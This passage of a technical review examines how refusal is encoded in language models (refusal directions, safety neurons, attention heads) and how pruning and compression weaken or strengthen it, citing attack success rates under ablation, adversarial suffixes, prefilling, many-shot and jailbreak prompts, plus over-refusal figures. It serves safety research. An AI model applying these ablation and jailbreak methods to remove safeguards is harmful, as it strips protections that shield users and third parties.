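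Finding several refusal directions does not necessarily mean that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because two directions at right angles in one layer can still interact when later layers combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, that erasing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations of any layer. They still found several directions that controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together raised the attack success rate further, and erasing four or more raised it above the rate from erasing the ordinary refusal direction.

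Rounding or pruning can shift or shorten a direction, although it cannot delete one the way it deletes a weight. A model with several independent refusal directions might still refuse after losing one of them. The evidence for independence is limited, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions toward the same target responses. A direction that controls refusal when a researcher manipulates it may also play little part in normal use. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that adversarial text in a prompt can change one of the independent directions without such manipulation.

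### Recognizing harm without refusing

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it could represent either the request's harmfulness or the model's decision to refuse. The two go together in most training examples. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated them by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

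They compared the activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, the same requests resembled ones that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The model seems to detect harm first and settle on a response a few tokens later. This may partly explain why attacks on Llama-2 succeeded more often when Chhabra and Khalili left those markers out.

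Zhao and colleagues found that two directions computed at these points had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one made a model refuse harmless requests, so that test alone could not show that the directions have different functions. The researchers therefore devised a question that reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. After a request, such as one for a cake recipe, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "No" looks like a refusal but here means that the request is harmless.

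Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the request, but the refusal direction only made the model more likely to sound like it was refusing.

Zhao and colleagues ran these experiments on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affected its internal signal of harm. If compression has a similar effect, a compressed model could detect harmful requests as well as the original and still answer them.

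### Neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained them with DPO to avoid harmful responses. To look for safety neurons, they ran each model before and after DPO on the same text and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed.

They then copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons from the safety-trained model into the model without safety training, one token at a time, as it wrote a response. Patching about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety gain, as measured by a separate model that scores how harmful a response is. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. The patched models predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

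This experiment shows that the activations of a small share of neurons are enough to make a model safer. It does not show that refusal would disappear without them, because Chen and colleagues added the activations to an unsafe model rather than removing them from a safe one. Their safety training could also only rescale activations in the MLP layers, so they could only have found changes in neurons, not in attention heads.

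Many of these neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but helpfulness required a different pattern of activation than safety did. When Chen and colleagues imposed the helpful pattern, the model became less safe. Compression could plausibly disturb the pattern that safety requires without removing any of the neurons.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) reworded harmful requests to make refusal more likely and identified neurons that became more active. Setting those neurons to zero increased the rate of harmful responses by 13.3% on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.2%. But accuracy in mathematics also fell by 18.2%, compared with 7.3% for the random neurons. The identified neurons therefore matter for ordinary tasks as well as safety, so they don't meet the second half of the definition behind Wei's subtraction.

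Setting a neuron to zero is also a crude test, because the rest of the network may respond badly to a value it has not encountered. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) warns that the resulting artifacts can be unrelated to safety. In tests on ten models that process both images and text, it instead replaces each neuron's activation with an average value and compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons. It also repeats the search to find backup neurons that take over once the first set is disabled.

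### Attention heads

Disabling a single attention head can make a chat model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, according to *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024). For each harmful request, Zhou and colleagues measured how much disabling a head changed the model's next-token probabilities. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling only the most influential of the 1,024 heads raised the average attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7b, a chat model built on the same pretrained Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

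The head disabled in that test could differ from one request to the next. Zhou and colleagues then looked for heads that mattered across a set of requests. Disabling the same head for every request in the Llama model raised the attack success rate by about 0.6 on two test sets, while most of the other heads had almost no effect. Disabling up to three heads together raised the rate slightly more, but beyond three it began to fall because the model started to produce nonsense, which Zhou and colleagues counted as a failed attack. Disabling the safety heads lowered scores on ordinary tasks only a little.

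The effect of disabling a head depended heavily on the method. Flattening the head's attention, so that it drew equally on all earlier tokens, raised the attack success rate. Shrinking the head's output to almost nothing while leaving its attention alone barely changed that rate when heads were selected across a whole set of requests.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract signs of harm from the prompt, and that they can no longer do so when their attention is flattened. They suggest that redundancy hides the effect of shrinking a head's output, which would be a case of self-repair. Another explanation is that the flattened head still writes to the residual stream, and its output may cause later layers to process the request as harmless. The two methods also picked out largely different heads, which makes a direct comparison difficult. Under either explanation, the figure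 of 0.64 probably overstates the effect of a compression method that simply deletes the head.

These heads seem to come more from pretraining than from safety training. The most important ones in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna overlapped considerably. When Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in the aligned model with those from the pretrained model, it remained almost as safe as before. So safety training must have made its decisive changes outside the attention weights, perhaps by teaching other parts of the model to act on signals the heads already supplied. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the weights for safety and for ordinary tasks overlap less in the MLP layers than in the attention layers.

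Evidence that refusal depends on a few heads is mixed in newer models. In Qwen3-4B, Yan and colleagues found heads that attend strongly to the empty space left for reasoning when the user has switched reasoning off. Disabling them weakened the internal refusal signal more than disabling random heads did. But in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) disabled every head in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time without reducing refusal, and heavier ablation produced gibberish instead of compliance. Refusal may depend on a few heads in some models and be spread more widely in others. Even Qwen3 dates from 2025, and a head found in a 2023 Llama model may have no counterpart in the much larger open models of late 2026.

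### Triggering a refusal or suppressing the answer

Removing any of these weights, directions or heads can make harmful answers more likely, so they count as suppressive components. A component might lower the probability of a harmful answer directly, or only indirectly, by making a refusal more likely.

A hypothetical example shows how to distinguish a part that promotes refusal from one that suppresses the harmful answer. Suppose a model starts its response to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time, a harmful answer 8% of the time and a change of subject 2% of the time. If a part multiplied the odds of refusal by 100, removing it would leave refusal at about 8%, the harmful answer at 73% and the change of subject at 18%. The harmful answer would still be four times as likely as the change of subject. If the part instead divided the odds of the harmful answer by ten, removing it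 would make that answer forty times as likely as the change of subject, though the model would still refuse about half the time.

None of these studies ran this comparison, but most of the evidence points toward triggering. The refusal direction produced refusal-like wording even when "No" meant that a request was harmless. Joad's various directions changed the style of the refusal. Wei's score measures how much a weight affects the probability of refusal text, so it would favor weights that help write refusals, whether or not they also hold back harmful text. Zhou's heads seem to act earlier and supply the cue for refusal, which makes them part of a gate.

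Some definitions emphasize detection. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method for finding neurons that activate on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Such a neuron might detect harm, trigger a refusal or inhibit an answer, and its activity alone cannot show which.

The role of Chen's neurons is the least clear. The researchers found no safety-related words among those the top neurons promote, so these neurons probably don't produce refusals directly. They may inhibit harmful text or influence refusal through later layers.

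Whether refusal depends on a trigger or an inhibitor affects how a model damaged by compression would behave. A trigger mainly influences how a response begins. If compression weakened it enough that the model began with something other than a refusal, the parts that write the answer could still work as usual, and the harmful answer would be as fluent as the model's other answers. An inhibitor that acted on every token would more likely fail gradually, with the model starting to answer and then breaking off or leaving out the dangerous details.

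## Parts that produce harmful answers and parts that hold back refusal

Experiments that disable chosen parts of a model show that some weights matter far more for harmful answers than for ordinary ones, and that some parts hold back refusal. These findings contradict much of the view that an aligned model is a harmful model with refusal added. On that view, writing a harmful answer takes only general ability, and only refusal prevents it. Damage might weaken refusal or ability, but it would never make the model refuse more.

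### Weights that support harmful answers

Wei and colleagues' importance score discards the sign. Orgad, Wei and colleagues kept it in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They used the same loss, but computed it on harmful answers instead of refusals:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right]$$

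Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I(W_{ij})$. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −5 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely, which means the weight supports that answer. If the gradient is +5, the score is +0.1 and removing the weight makes the answer about 10% more likely, so the weight is a suppressive component. An unsigned score would be 0.1 in both cases and couldn't distinguish them.

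Aligned models rarely give harmful answers, so the researchers disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They listed the weights with the most negative scores, then dropped from the list any that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They judged this second group by unsigned score, because a weight with a strong influence in either direction is worth keeping. They then set the weights still on the list to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

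Because fewer harmful answers could just mean more refusals, Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer (prefilling). They rated the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives high scores only to specific, relevant information, so gibberish scores low. On requests from the same collection they had used to choose which weights to prune, harmfulness fell by 82% to 95%, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points. Unable to refuse, the pruned models often produced repetitive nonsense.

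Pruning had a weaker effect on a separate collection of harmful requests. It lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models still scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). An attack that fills the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests also worked fairly well on the pruned Llama. With 256 examples, pruning lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.24, but with 16 examples the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original.

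The effect depended on which weights were removed. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed neither harmfulness nor ability. Removing the weights ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmfulness less than removing the chosen ones did.

The chosen weights also contribute to more than one kind of harm. Removing weights selected on malware requests alone reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had excluded requests that fit both the selection and test categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when the test category was privacy violation. But the weights don't account for all misbehavior. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, for example, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, and removing the harmful-answer weights beforehand prevented this only occasionally.

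Factual knowledge was much harder to isolate. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method to remove the weights behind correct trivia answers, harmful answers declined roughly in step with trivia accuracy. Some of this decline is expected, since a useful harmful answer needs facts. Other abilities fall somewhere in between. An earlier study, *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024), removed neurons that were more active on computer code than on general text. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned in many small steps and recalculated the scores each time to allow for self-repair.

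### What preference training changes

If safety training only added a mechanism for refusing, the weights that produce harmful answers should be about as hard to isolate after training as before. Orgad and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve without losing more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy. Only the later checkpoints were tested with refusal disabled.

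| Checkpoint | Prefilling | Prefilling, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | |
| After mid-training | 46% | |
| After long-context training | 70% | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| After DPO | 98% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduced harmful answers largely by making the model refuse more, so much of the benefit disappeared when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal. After DPO, most of the benefit remained. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced harmful answers by only 12% in the Mistral chat model without explicit safety training. Preference training therefore seems to change how a model produces harmful answers as well as when it refuses. But the checkpoints also differ in total training, and the researchers say that only a controlled experiment could show whether DPO is responsible. They also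 could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, but separation improved with each larger version.

The role of the isolated weights is less clear. They might compose the harmful answer, or they might be a bottleneck that the answer has to pass through while other parts compose most of it. Removing them shows that harmful answers depend on them, but they can't produce such answers alone, since a model with only these weights left does not work at all.

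Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, which supports the idea of a bottleneck. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model about malware, poisons and fraud, so most of the knowledge must have survived pruning. But some of the restored answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer without any usable content, and another language model rated them less useful to an attacker than the unpruned models' answers.

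If there is a bottleneck for harmful answers, it is spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues looked for a short run of layers in which pruning would have the same effect as pruning throughout the model. For refusal, they found a run of five to seven layers in each model (11% to 16% of the total). For harmful answers, pruning had to cover half the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in either Qwen model. Losing a few neighboring layers could therefore remove refusal while leaving much of the ability to write harmful answers.

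### When the same weights hold back refusal

The pruned models also refused far too often. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14B version began 73% of its responses with an apology. The pruned models almost always refused to explain why a request was harmful. They could still explain the harm when given the opening of an answer, though somewhat less well than before pruning.

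Some of the removed weights must therefore have been holding refusal back. The signed score can't distinguish these from weights that help produce the harmful answer, because both make that answer more likely and so get negative scores.

Removing the weights with the most positive scores instead reduced refusal of harmful requests from 85% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 4% in Qwen2.5-14B. Trivia accuracy hardly changed. Wei and colleagues' method removes about 2,600 times as many weights for a similar loss of refusal, yet in Llama the two methods' sets had almost no weights in common. A single list of safety-critical weights would therefore probably not include everything that compression would have to preserve.

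### Parts that hold back refusal in reasoning models

Attention heads can hold back refusal too. The clearest examples come from reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Many of these models comply with harmful requests more often than ordinary chat models do.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would refuse, then applied it throughout the model's reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose to a level typical of well-aligned models and stayed there. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

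The high level during the reasoning may not mean that the model was about to refuse. The researchers trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect harm. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm separately from refusal. Harm detection is a weaker explanation for the sudden drop, because the request is still just as harmful at the end of the reasoning.

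To find the cause, Yin and colleagues ran the probe separately on each attention head's output at the end of the reasoning. A small share of the heads, mostly in later layers, strongly lowered the predicted chance of refusal. Disabling 3% of all heads reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10% in poorly aligned models. Without any intervention, the models DeepSeek made by training Llama 8B and Qwen 7B on the reasoning of its larger R1 model gave harmful responses to 32% and 31% of plain harmful requests, respectively.

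The safety classifier that judged these responses would probably rate nonsense as harmless. The researchers disabled no more than 3% of heads in this test because disabling more can make a model's text incoherent. They also warn that the same heads may serve other tasks. Fine-tuning gives some independent evidence that the models had kept the ability to refuse. Training on just 700 examples, chosen for the size of the drop, cut harmful responses to 5% in the Llama model and 3% in the Qwen model.

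Other heads in reasoning models support refusal, and those that Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B were mostly in the early layers. If the same pattern held within a single model, removing early or late layers could have opposite effects on refusal.

Reasoning ability may interfere with refusal. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied the same two DeepSeek models. Adding safety instructions or examples to the prompt lowered the rate of harmful responses, in one case from 29% to 1%, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%. The researchers then removed weights important for reasoning text but not for a set of safety examples. Both models became clearly safer, whereas removing 20% of weights at random made no difference.

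Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training had masked refusal rather than erased it. But their method protected the weights most important for the safety examples while removing at least a tenth of the model. The gain could come partly from that protection, and the experiment doesn't show that the removed weights act on refusal directly.

Even the parts that answer multiple-choice questions can make refusal less likely. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model usually refused the questions when they had no answer options, but almost always picked a letter when they did. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.64 and raised the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal from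 under 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect. The heads may hold back refusal only by making the letters more likely. The effect was small, and it was even weaker in Qwen3-8B.

### Pruning a model to make it safer

If some weights support harmful answers, a developer could remove them on purpose. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this without computing gradients, which saves memory. The method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input while the model writes a response, then compares the scores for unsafe and safe responses. It prunes one weight matrix at a time, checks several candidate models after each step, and stops after removing about 3% of the weights. The table shows the results before and after pruning, with answer quality rated from 1 to 10 by another language model.

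| Model | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, further fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

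Every model became safer but gave worse answers. Over-refusal rose in all but the Llama model, whose safety training had broken down during later fine-tuning. The weights had to be removed gradually, because removing 3% of Mistral 7B's weights in a single pass left 11.2% of responses unsafe and cut answer quality to 2.70.

Much of the improvement came from extra refusals. Mistral 7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Si and colleagues describe their method as removing the parts of the network responsible for unsafe behavior, but they did not test the pruned models with refusal disabled. The removed weights may have been holding back refusal rather than producing harmful answers. The score can't distinguish between the two, because weights that work against an unsafe response can be just as active while the model writes that response as weights that support it.

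### Why random damage can push either way

Since some parts support refusal and others oppose it, damage to a model has no fixed effect on safety. The signed score helps to show why. If someone removes a random share $f$ of the weights, the expected change in the loss on harmful answers is approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -f \sum_{i,j} I(W_{ij})$$

with the sum taken over every weight in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of the weights supporting harmful answers add up to −50 and those of the suppressive weights to +48. The total is −2, so removing 1% of the weights raises the loss by 0.02 and makes harmful answers very slightly less likely. If the suppressive weights added up to +52 instead, the same damage would make harmful answers very slightly more likely. The approximation holds only for light pruning, because removing many weights changes what the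 remaining ones do.

The experiments with random pruning are consistent with this. Safety did not change noticeably when Orgad and colleagues removed tiny random sets or when Li and colleagues removed a random 20%. Removing a random 10% did weaken safety in Wei and colleagues' tests, but it also reduced ability.

Most compression methods try to keep the weights that matter for ordinary text, so their effect on safety depends on which weights seem dispensable by that standard. The compressed model will comply more often if those weights mainly support refusal, and refuse more often if they mainly hold it back.

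## Pruning: why the weights behind refusal can get cut

Pruning saves memory by deleting the weights that seem to matter least for ordinary text. These can include weights that refusal depends on. A model can also lose refusals because pruning damages it in general.

### How pruning methods choose weights

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why this works poorly. Suppose a neuron computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and $w_1$ is the smaller weight. Magnitude pruning deletes $w_1$, even if $x_1$ is usually so much larger than $x_2$ that $w_1x_1$ contributes more to the result. In that case, $w_2$ is the one to delete. Large language models have many such imbalances because a few of their activations are about 100 times the typical size.

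Sun and colleagues' own method, Wanda, therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ on every token of the calibration data, and the norm $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Wanda compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, then deletes the lowest-scoring share of each group and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. It prunes the layers in order, computing each layer's inputs after the earlier layers have been pruned.

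These experiments used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, as calibration data. Removing half the weights of Llama-2 7B with Wanda lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 59.7% to 56.2%, while magnitude pruning lowered it to 51.1%. The 70B version lost almost no accuracy with Wanda.

SparseGPT, a slightly older method, aims to keep each pruned layer's outputs on the calibration data as close as possible to the original ones. It also accounts for how inputs vary together and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. Sun and colleagues show that without the interactions between inputs and a small constant added for numerical stability, SparseGPT's score is the square of Wanda's, so the two would rank the weights identically.

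### The calibration blind spot

Both scores depend on the calibration text, and web text seldom contains harmful requests. An input that is active only on such requests will have a small norm, so the weights that multiply it will get low scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two weights feed the same output. The first is 0.8 and reads an input that signals a harmful request. On ordinary text that input has a norm of 0.1, so the weight scores 0.08. The second weight is 0.1, but its input has a norm of 2, so it scores 0.2. If Wanda has to remove one of them, it removes the first. With harmful requests in the calibration data, the first norm might rise to 3 and the score to 2.4, and Wanda would keep the weight. Magnitude pruning would keep the first weight in either case because it is larger.

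A few harmful requests in the calibration data may not be enough to protect the weights behind refusal. If an input has the value $a$ on a share $f$ of $T$ tokens and is zero elsewhere, its norm is $a\sqrt{fT}$. An input active on one token in 10,000 must therefore be 100 times as strong as one that is always active to have the same norm. Web text also lacks the tokens that mark the end of a user's turn in a chat, where Zhao and colleagues found that chat models settle on a refusal.

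The argument fits some weights better than others. The last matrix of an MLP takes individual neurons as input, and some of these may hardly activate on ordinary text. Other matrices take their input from the residual stream, where the refusal direction is a pattern across many numbers that are also active on ordinary text. The norm of any one of those numbers is therefore little help in detecting the pattern.

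Calibration data also matters less for Wanda than for SparseGPT, at least for ordinary ability. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compares several calibration sets for removing 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. With SparseGPT, the pruned model scored 40.0 when calibrated on C4 and 58.8 with the best set. With Wanda, the worst and best scores were only 4.4 points apart. This is probably because SparseGPT uses the data both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the ones that remain. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, switching from C4 to the set that had worked best for Llama changed the score by 13.9 points even with Wanda.

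### Testing the blind spot on refusal

Chhabra and Khalili pruned half the weights of Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B Instruct with Wanda, using two calibration sets. As in Wei and colleagues' experiments, one set contained ordinary instructions and the other contained harmful requests with Llama-2's refusals. They also tried magnitude pruning, but it damaged Llama-3 too badly for safety tests to be worthwhile. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

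| Model | Plain request | Adversarial suffix | Manipulated token choice, with chat markers | Manipulated token choice, without markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unpruned | 16% | 9% | 0.6% | 27% |
| Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | 0% | 26% |
| Wanda, ordinary text | 17% | 24% | 2.2% | 31.6% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% | 1% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3, unpruned | 1% | 1% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% | 7% | 7.6% |
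| Wanda, ordinary text | 4% | 13% | 11.2% | 12% |

Calibrating on refusals left both models safer than calibrating on ordinary text in nearly every test, as the blind-spot argument predicts. The differences were largest on requests with adversarial suffixes. On plain requests, Llama-2 did equally well with either set, and the gap for Llama-3 was only three requests out of 100. The calibration requests came from the same collection as the test requests, so the benefit might be smaller for other kinds of harm.

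Protecting refusal in this way reduced the models' ability only slightly. In Llama-2, average accuracy on Chhabra and Khalili's five tasks was 59.5% with refusals and 61.2% with ordinary text. In Llama-3, it was 61.4% with refusals and 61.7% with ordinary text.

Magnitude pruning had the worst result in the table, raising attack success on plain requests from 16% to 60%. Calibration can't explain this result, because magnitude pruning uses no calibration data. It also left Llama-2 with the lowest accuracy of the pruned versions, about 54%, so some of the counted successes may be gibberish rather than compliance.

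Removing whole layers can weaken refusal even when the calibration data includes safety examples. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* scores each layer as one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, then removes the lowest-scoring layers, which change the residual stream least. One sixth of the 126 calibration examples came from a safety dataset that mixed harmful and harmless requests. After the four small models lost between an eighth and a quarter of their layers, their refusal rates on unsafe prompts still fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. They also lost nearly all their ability in mathematics and function calling (producing the commands that operate other software). The study did not test whether the answers to unsafe prompts were useful.

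Protecting particular parts of a model seems to help as well. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) builds on a method that selects what to prune for each prompt after a quick first pass through the model. If the prompt appears adversarial from that pass, the modified method leaves parts that matter for alignment unpruned. With 30% pruning, Llama-2 7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 12B all refused more adversarial requests than under the original method, by up to 50% for the same amount of computation.

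### What happens to the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili also looked for the refusal direction in their compressed models, including four quantized ones. At 50% compression, they could still control refusal in every model by either erasing or adding a single direction.

Pruning often changed where the direction worked best. The researchers computed a candidate direction for each layer and each of the last few tokens of the prompt, then picked the most effective one. The chosen layer or token differed from the original in four of the five pruned models and in none of the quantized ones. In unpruned Llama-2, for example, the best direction came from layer 14 at the last token, but after magnitude pruning it came from layer 12, four tokens earlier.

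The direction also seemed to change in the pruned models, where its cosine similarity with the original ranged from 0.34 to 0.90, compared with at least 0.99 in the quantized models. Chhabra and Khalili argue that this explains why quantized models tend to be safer than pruned ones, a pattern already reported in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, a 2024 study of five compression techniques.

Their own results count against this explanation. Models calibrated on refusals were safer than models calibrated on ordinary text, even though calibrating on refusals changed the direction more. The direction's similarity to the original was 0.35 with refusals and 0.54 with ordinary text in Llama-2, and 0.73 and 0.90 in Llama-3.

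The similarity figures may also exaggerate the change. All but one compare directions taken from different places, and Zhao and colleagues' results for Llama-2 show that such directions can differ greatly even within a single unpruned model. The one pruned model whose direction came from the same place as before pruning had the highest similarity, 0.90. The choice of place may be unstable too, since it depended on how the candidates performed on just 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

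Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 and deleting half the weights both compress a model by 50%, but the first changes its behavior far less, so one would expect it to change the refusal direction less too.

### Strengthening the original direction

Even if the altered direction is only a symptom, strengthening the original one might restore some refusals. Chhabra and Khalili's repair, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), edits the matrices that write to the residual stream in the layer the original direction $r$ came from:

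$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

For an input $x$, the edited matrix outputs $Wx + \alpha\, r\,(r^{\top}Wx)$. The term in parentheses measures how strongly the original output points along $r$, so the edit amplifies any refusal signal the layer still produces, but adds nothing if there is none. It multiplies the signal by $1 + \alpha\lVert r\rVert^2$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the value used for attention, a direction of length 5 would strengthen the signal by 50%.

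The repair lowered most attack success rates, by up to 41% in relative terms. For Llama-2 pruned on ordinary text, a 41% cut takes the success rate with adversarial suffixes from 24% to about 14%, still above the original 9%. For magnitude-pruned Llama-2, the success rate on plain requests fell by a fifth, which would leave the model answering almost half of them. Accuracy on the five tasks changed by at most two points.

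Some of the Llama-3 figures are hard to reconcile with the table. Chhabra and Khalili report that one model improved by 18.4%, but it had answered only one request in 100, so it could not have improved by that amount. They also did not test the repaired models for over-refusal. The edit fills in some of the zeros that pruning created, so one layer becomes less compressed.

### When light pruning makes a model refuse more

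Lighter pruning can have the opposite effect. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights in three 7B chat models. They then inserted 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals, for example by asking it to play a character with no rules.

Pruning 20% of Llama-2 Chat's attention weights raised its refusal rates by 8.5% on average, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna's refusals increased moderately, and Mistral, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed. *Compressed but Compromised?*, a 2025 workshop paper, likewise reports that 10–30% pruning made models more resistant to jailbreaks and that heavier pruning made them less resistant.

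These results don't contradict Chhabra and Khalili's, because the amounts pruned are so different. Attention accounts for about a third of the weights in Llama-2 7B's layers, so removing 20% of the attention weights removes only about 7% of the total. Hasan and colleagues also found that pruning the MLPs, or all the layers evenly, helped less.

Their other two tests offer weaker support. The first used the same jailbreaks with a different set of harmful requests. Unpruned Llama-2 failed to refuse 21 of 5,720 prompts, compared with 14 at 20% pruning and 25 at 30%. The second tested adversarial suffixes on only ten requests. The attack succeeded four times on the original model, five times at 10% pruning, four at 20%, none at 30% and four at 40%. Hasan and colleagues call the result at 30% statistically significant ($p = 0.03$), but it was one of four comparisons and would not be significant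 after correcting for that.

The researchers offer several explanations for the improvement, including that pruning sharpens attention, so the jailbreak distracts the model less from the harmful task. In Llama-2, the words of the harmful task attended more to each other after pruning, and this measure peaked at 20% pruning, as refusal did. But the measure excludes the tokens just before the response, where the model settles on a refusal, and the researchers did not change attention directly to see whether refusal followed.

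They also found that pruned Llama-2 gave jailbreak text a lower probability than the original did. They take this as a sign that the pruned model is better at detecting unnatural prompts. But giving a prompt a lower probability does not by itself cause a refusal, and a model can refuse more without doing so. When Si and colleagues pruned weights to make a model safer, its predictions on unsafe prompts stayed almost the same, but in its responses it gave a lower probability to the first token of an unsafe answer and a higher one to refusal phrases.

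Hasan and colleagues suggest that both findings reflect regularization, meaning that a simpler model generalizes better to unfamiliar inputs. They support this with simulated linear regressions in which deleting 30% of the weights usually lowered the error on new data. Most of the reductions were tiny, such as from 1.48 to 1.45, and in one setting the error rose. These simulations are weak evidence about refusal in a chat model.

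Pruning may simply have made the models worse at following a complicated jailbreak. Hasan and colleagues reject this because scores on standard tests barely fell, but most of those tests were multiple-choice, which can miss damage. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers from a Mistral model. Its average on multiple-choice tasks rose from 69.3 to 69.8, while its average on tasks that require writing an answer fell from 22.3 to 13.2. Small errors in the probabilities matter little when the model only chooses between a few options, but they accumulate over a long answer. The same problem may appear in Hasan and colleagues' results, where Llama-2's score on written mathematics problems fell from 19.7% to 18.2% at 20% pruning and to 15.5% at 30%.

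Light pruning may also remove weights that suppress refusal, in which case the model should refuse harmless requests more often too. Hasan and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so their results don't show whether the pruned model recognizes jailbreaks better or simply refuses more often.

### Low-rank factorization

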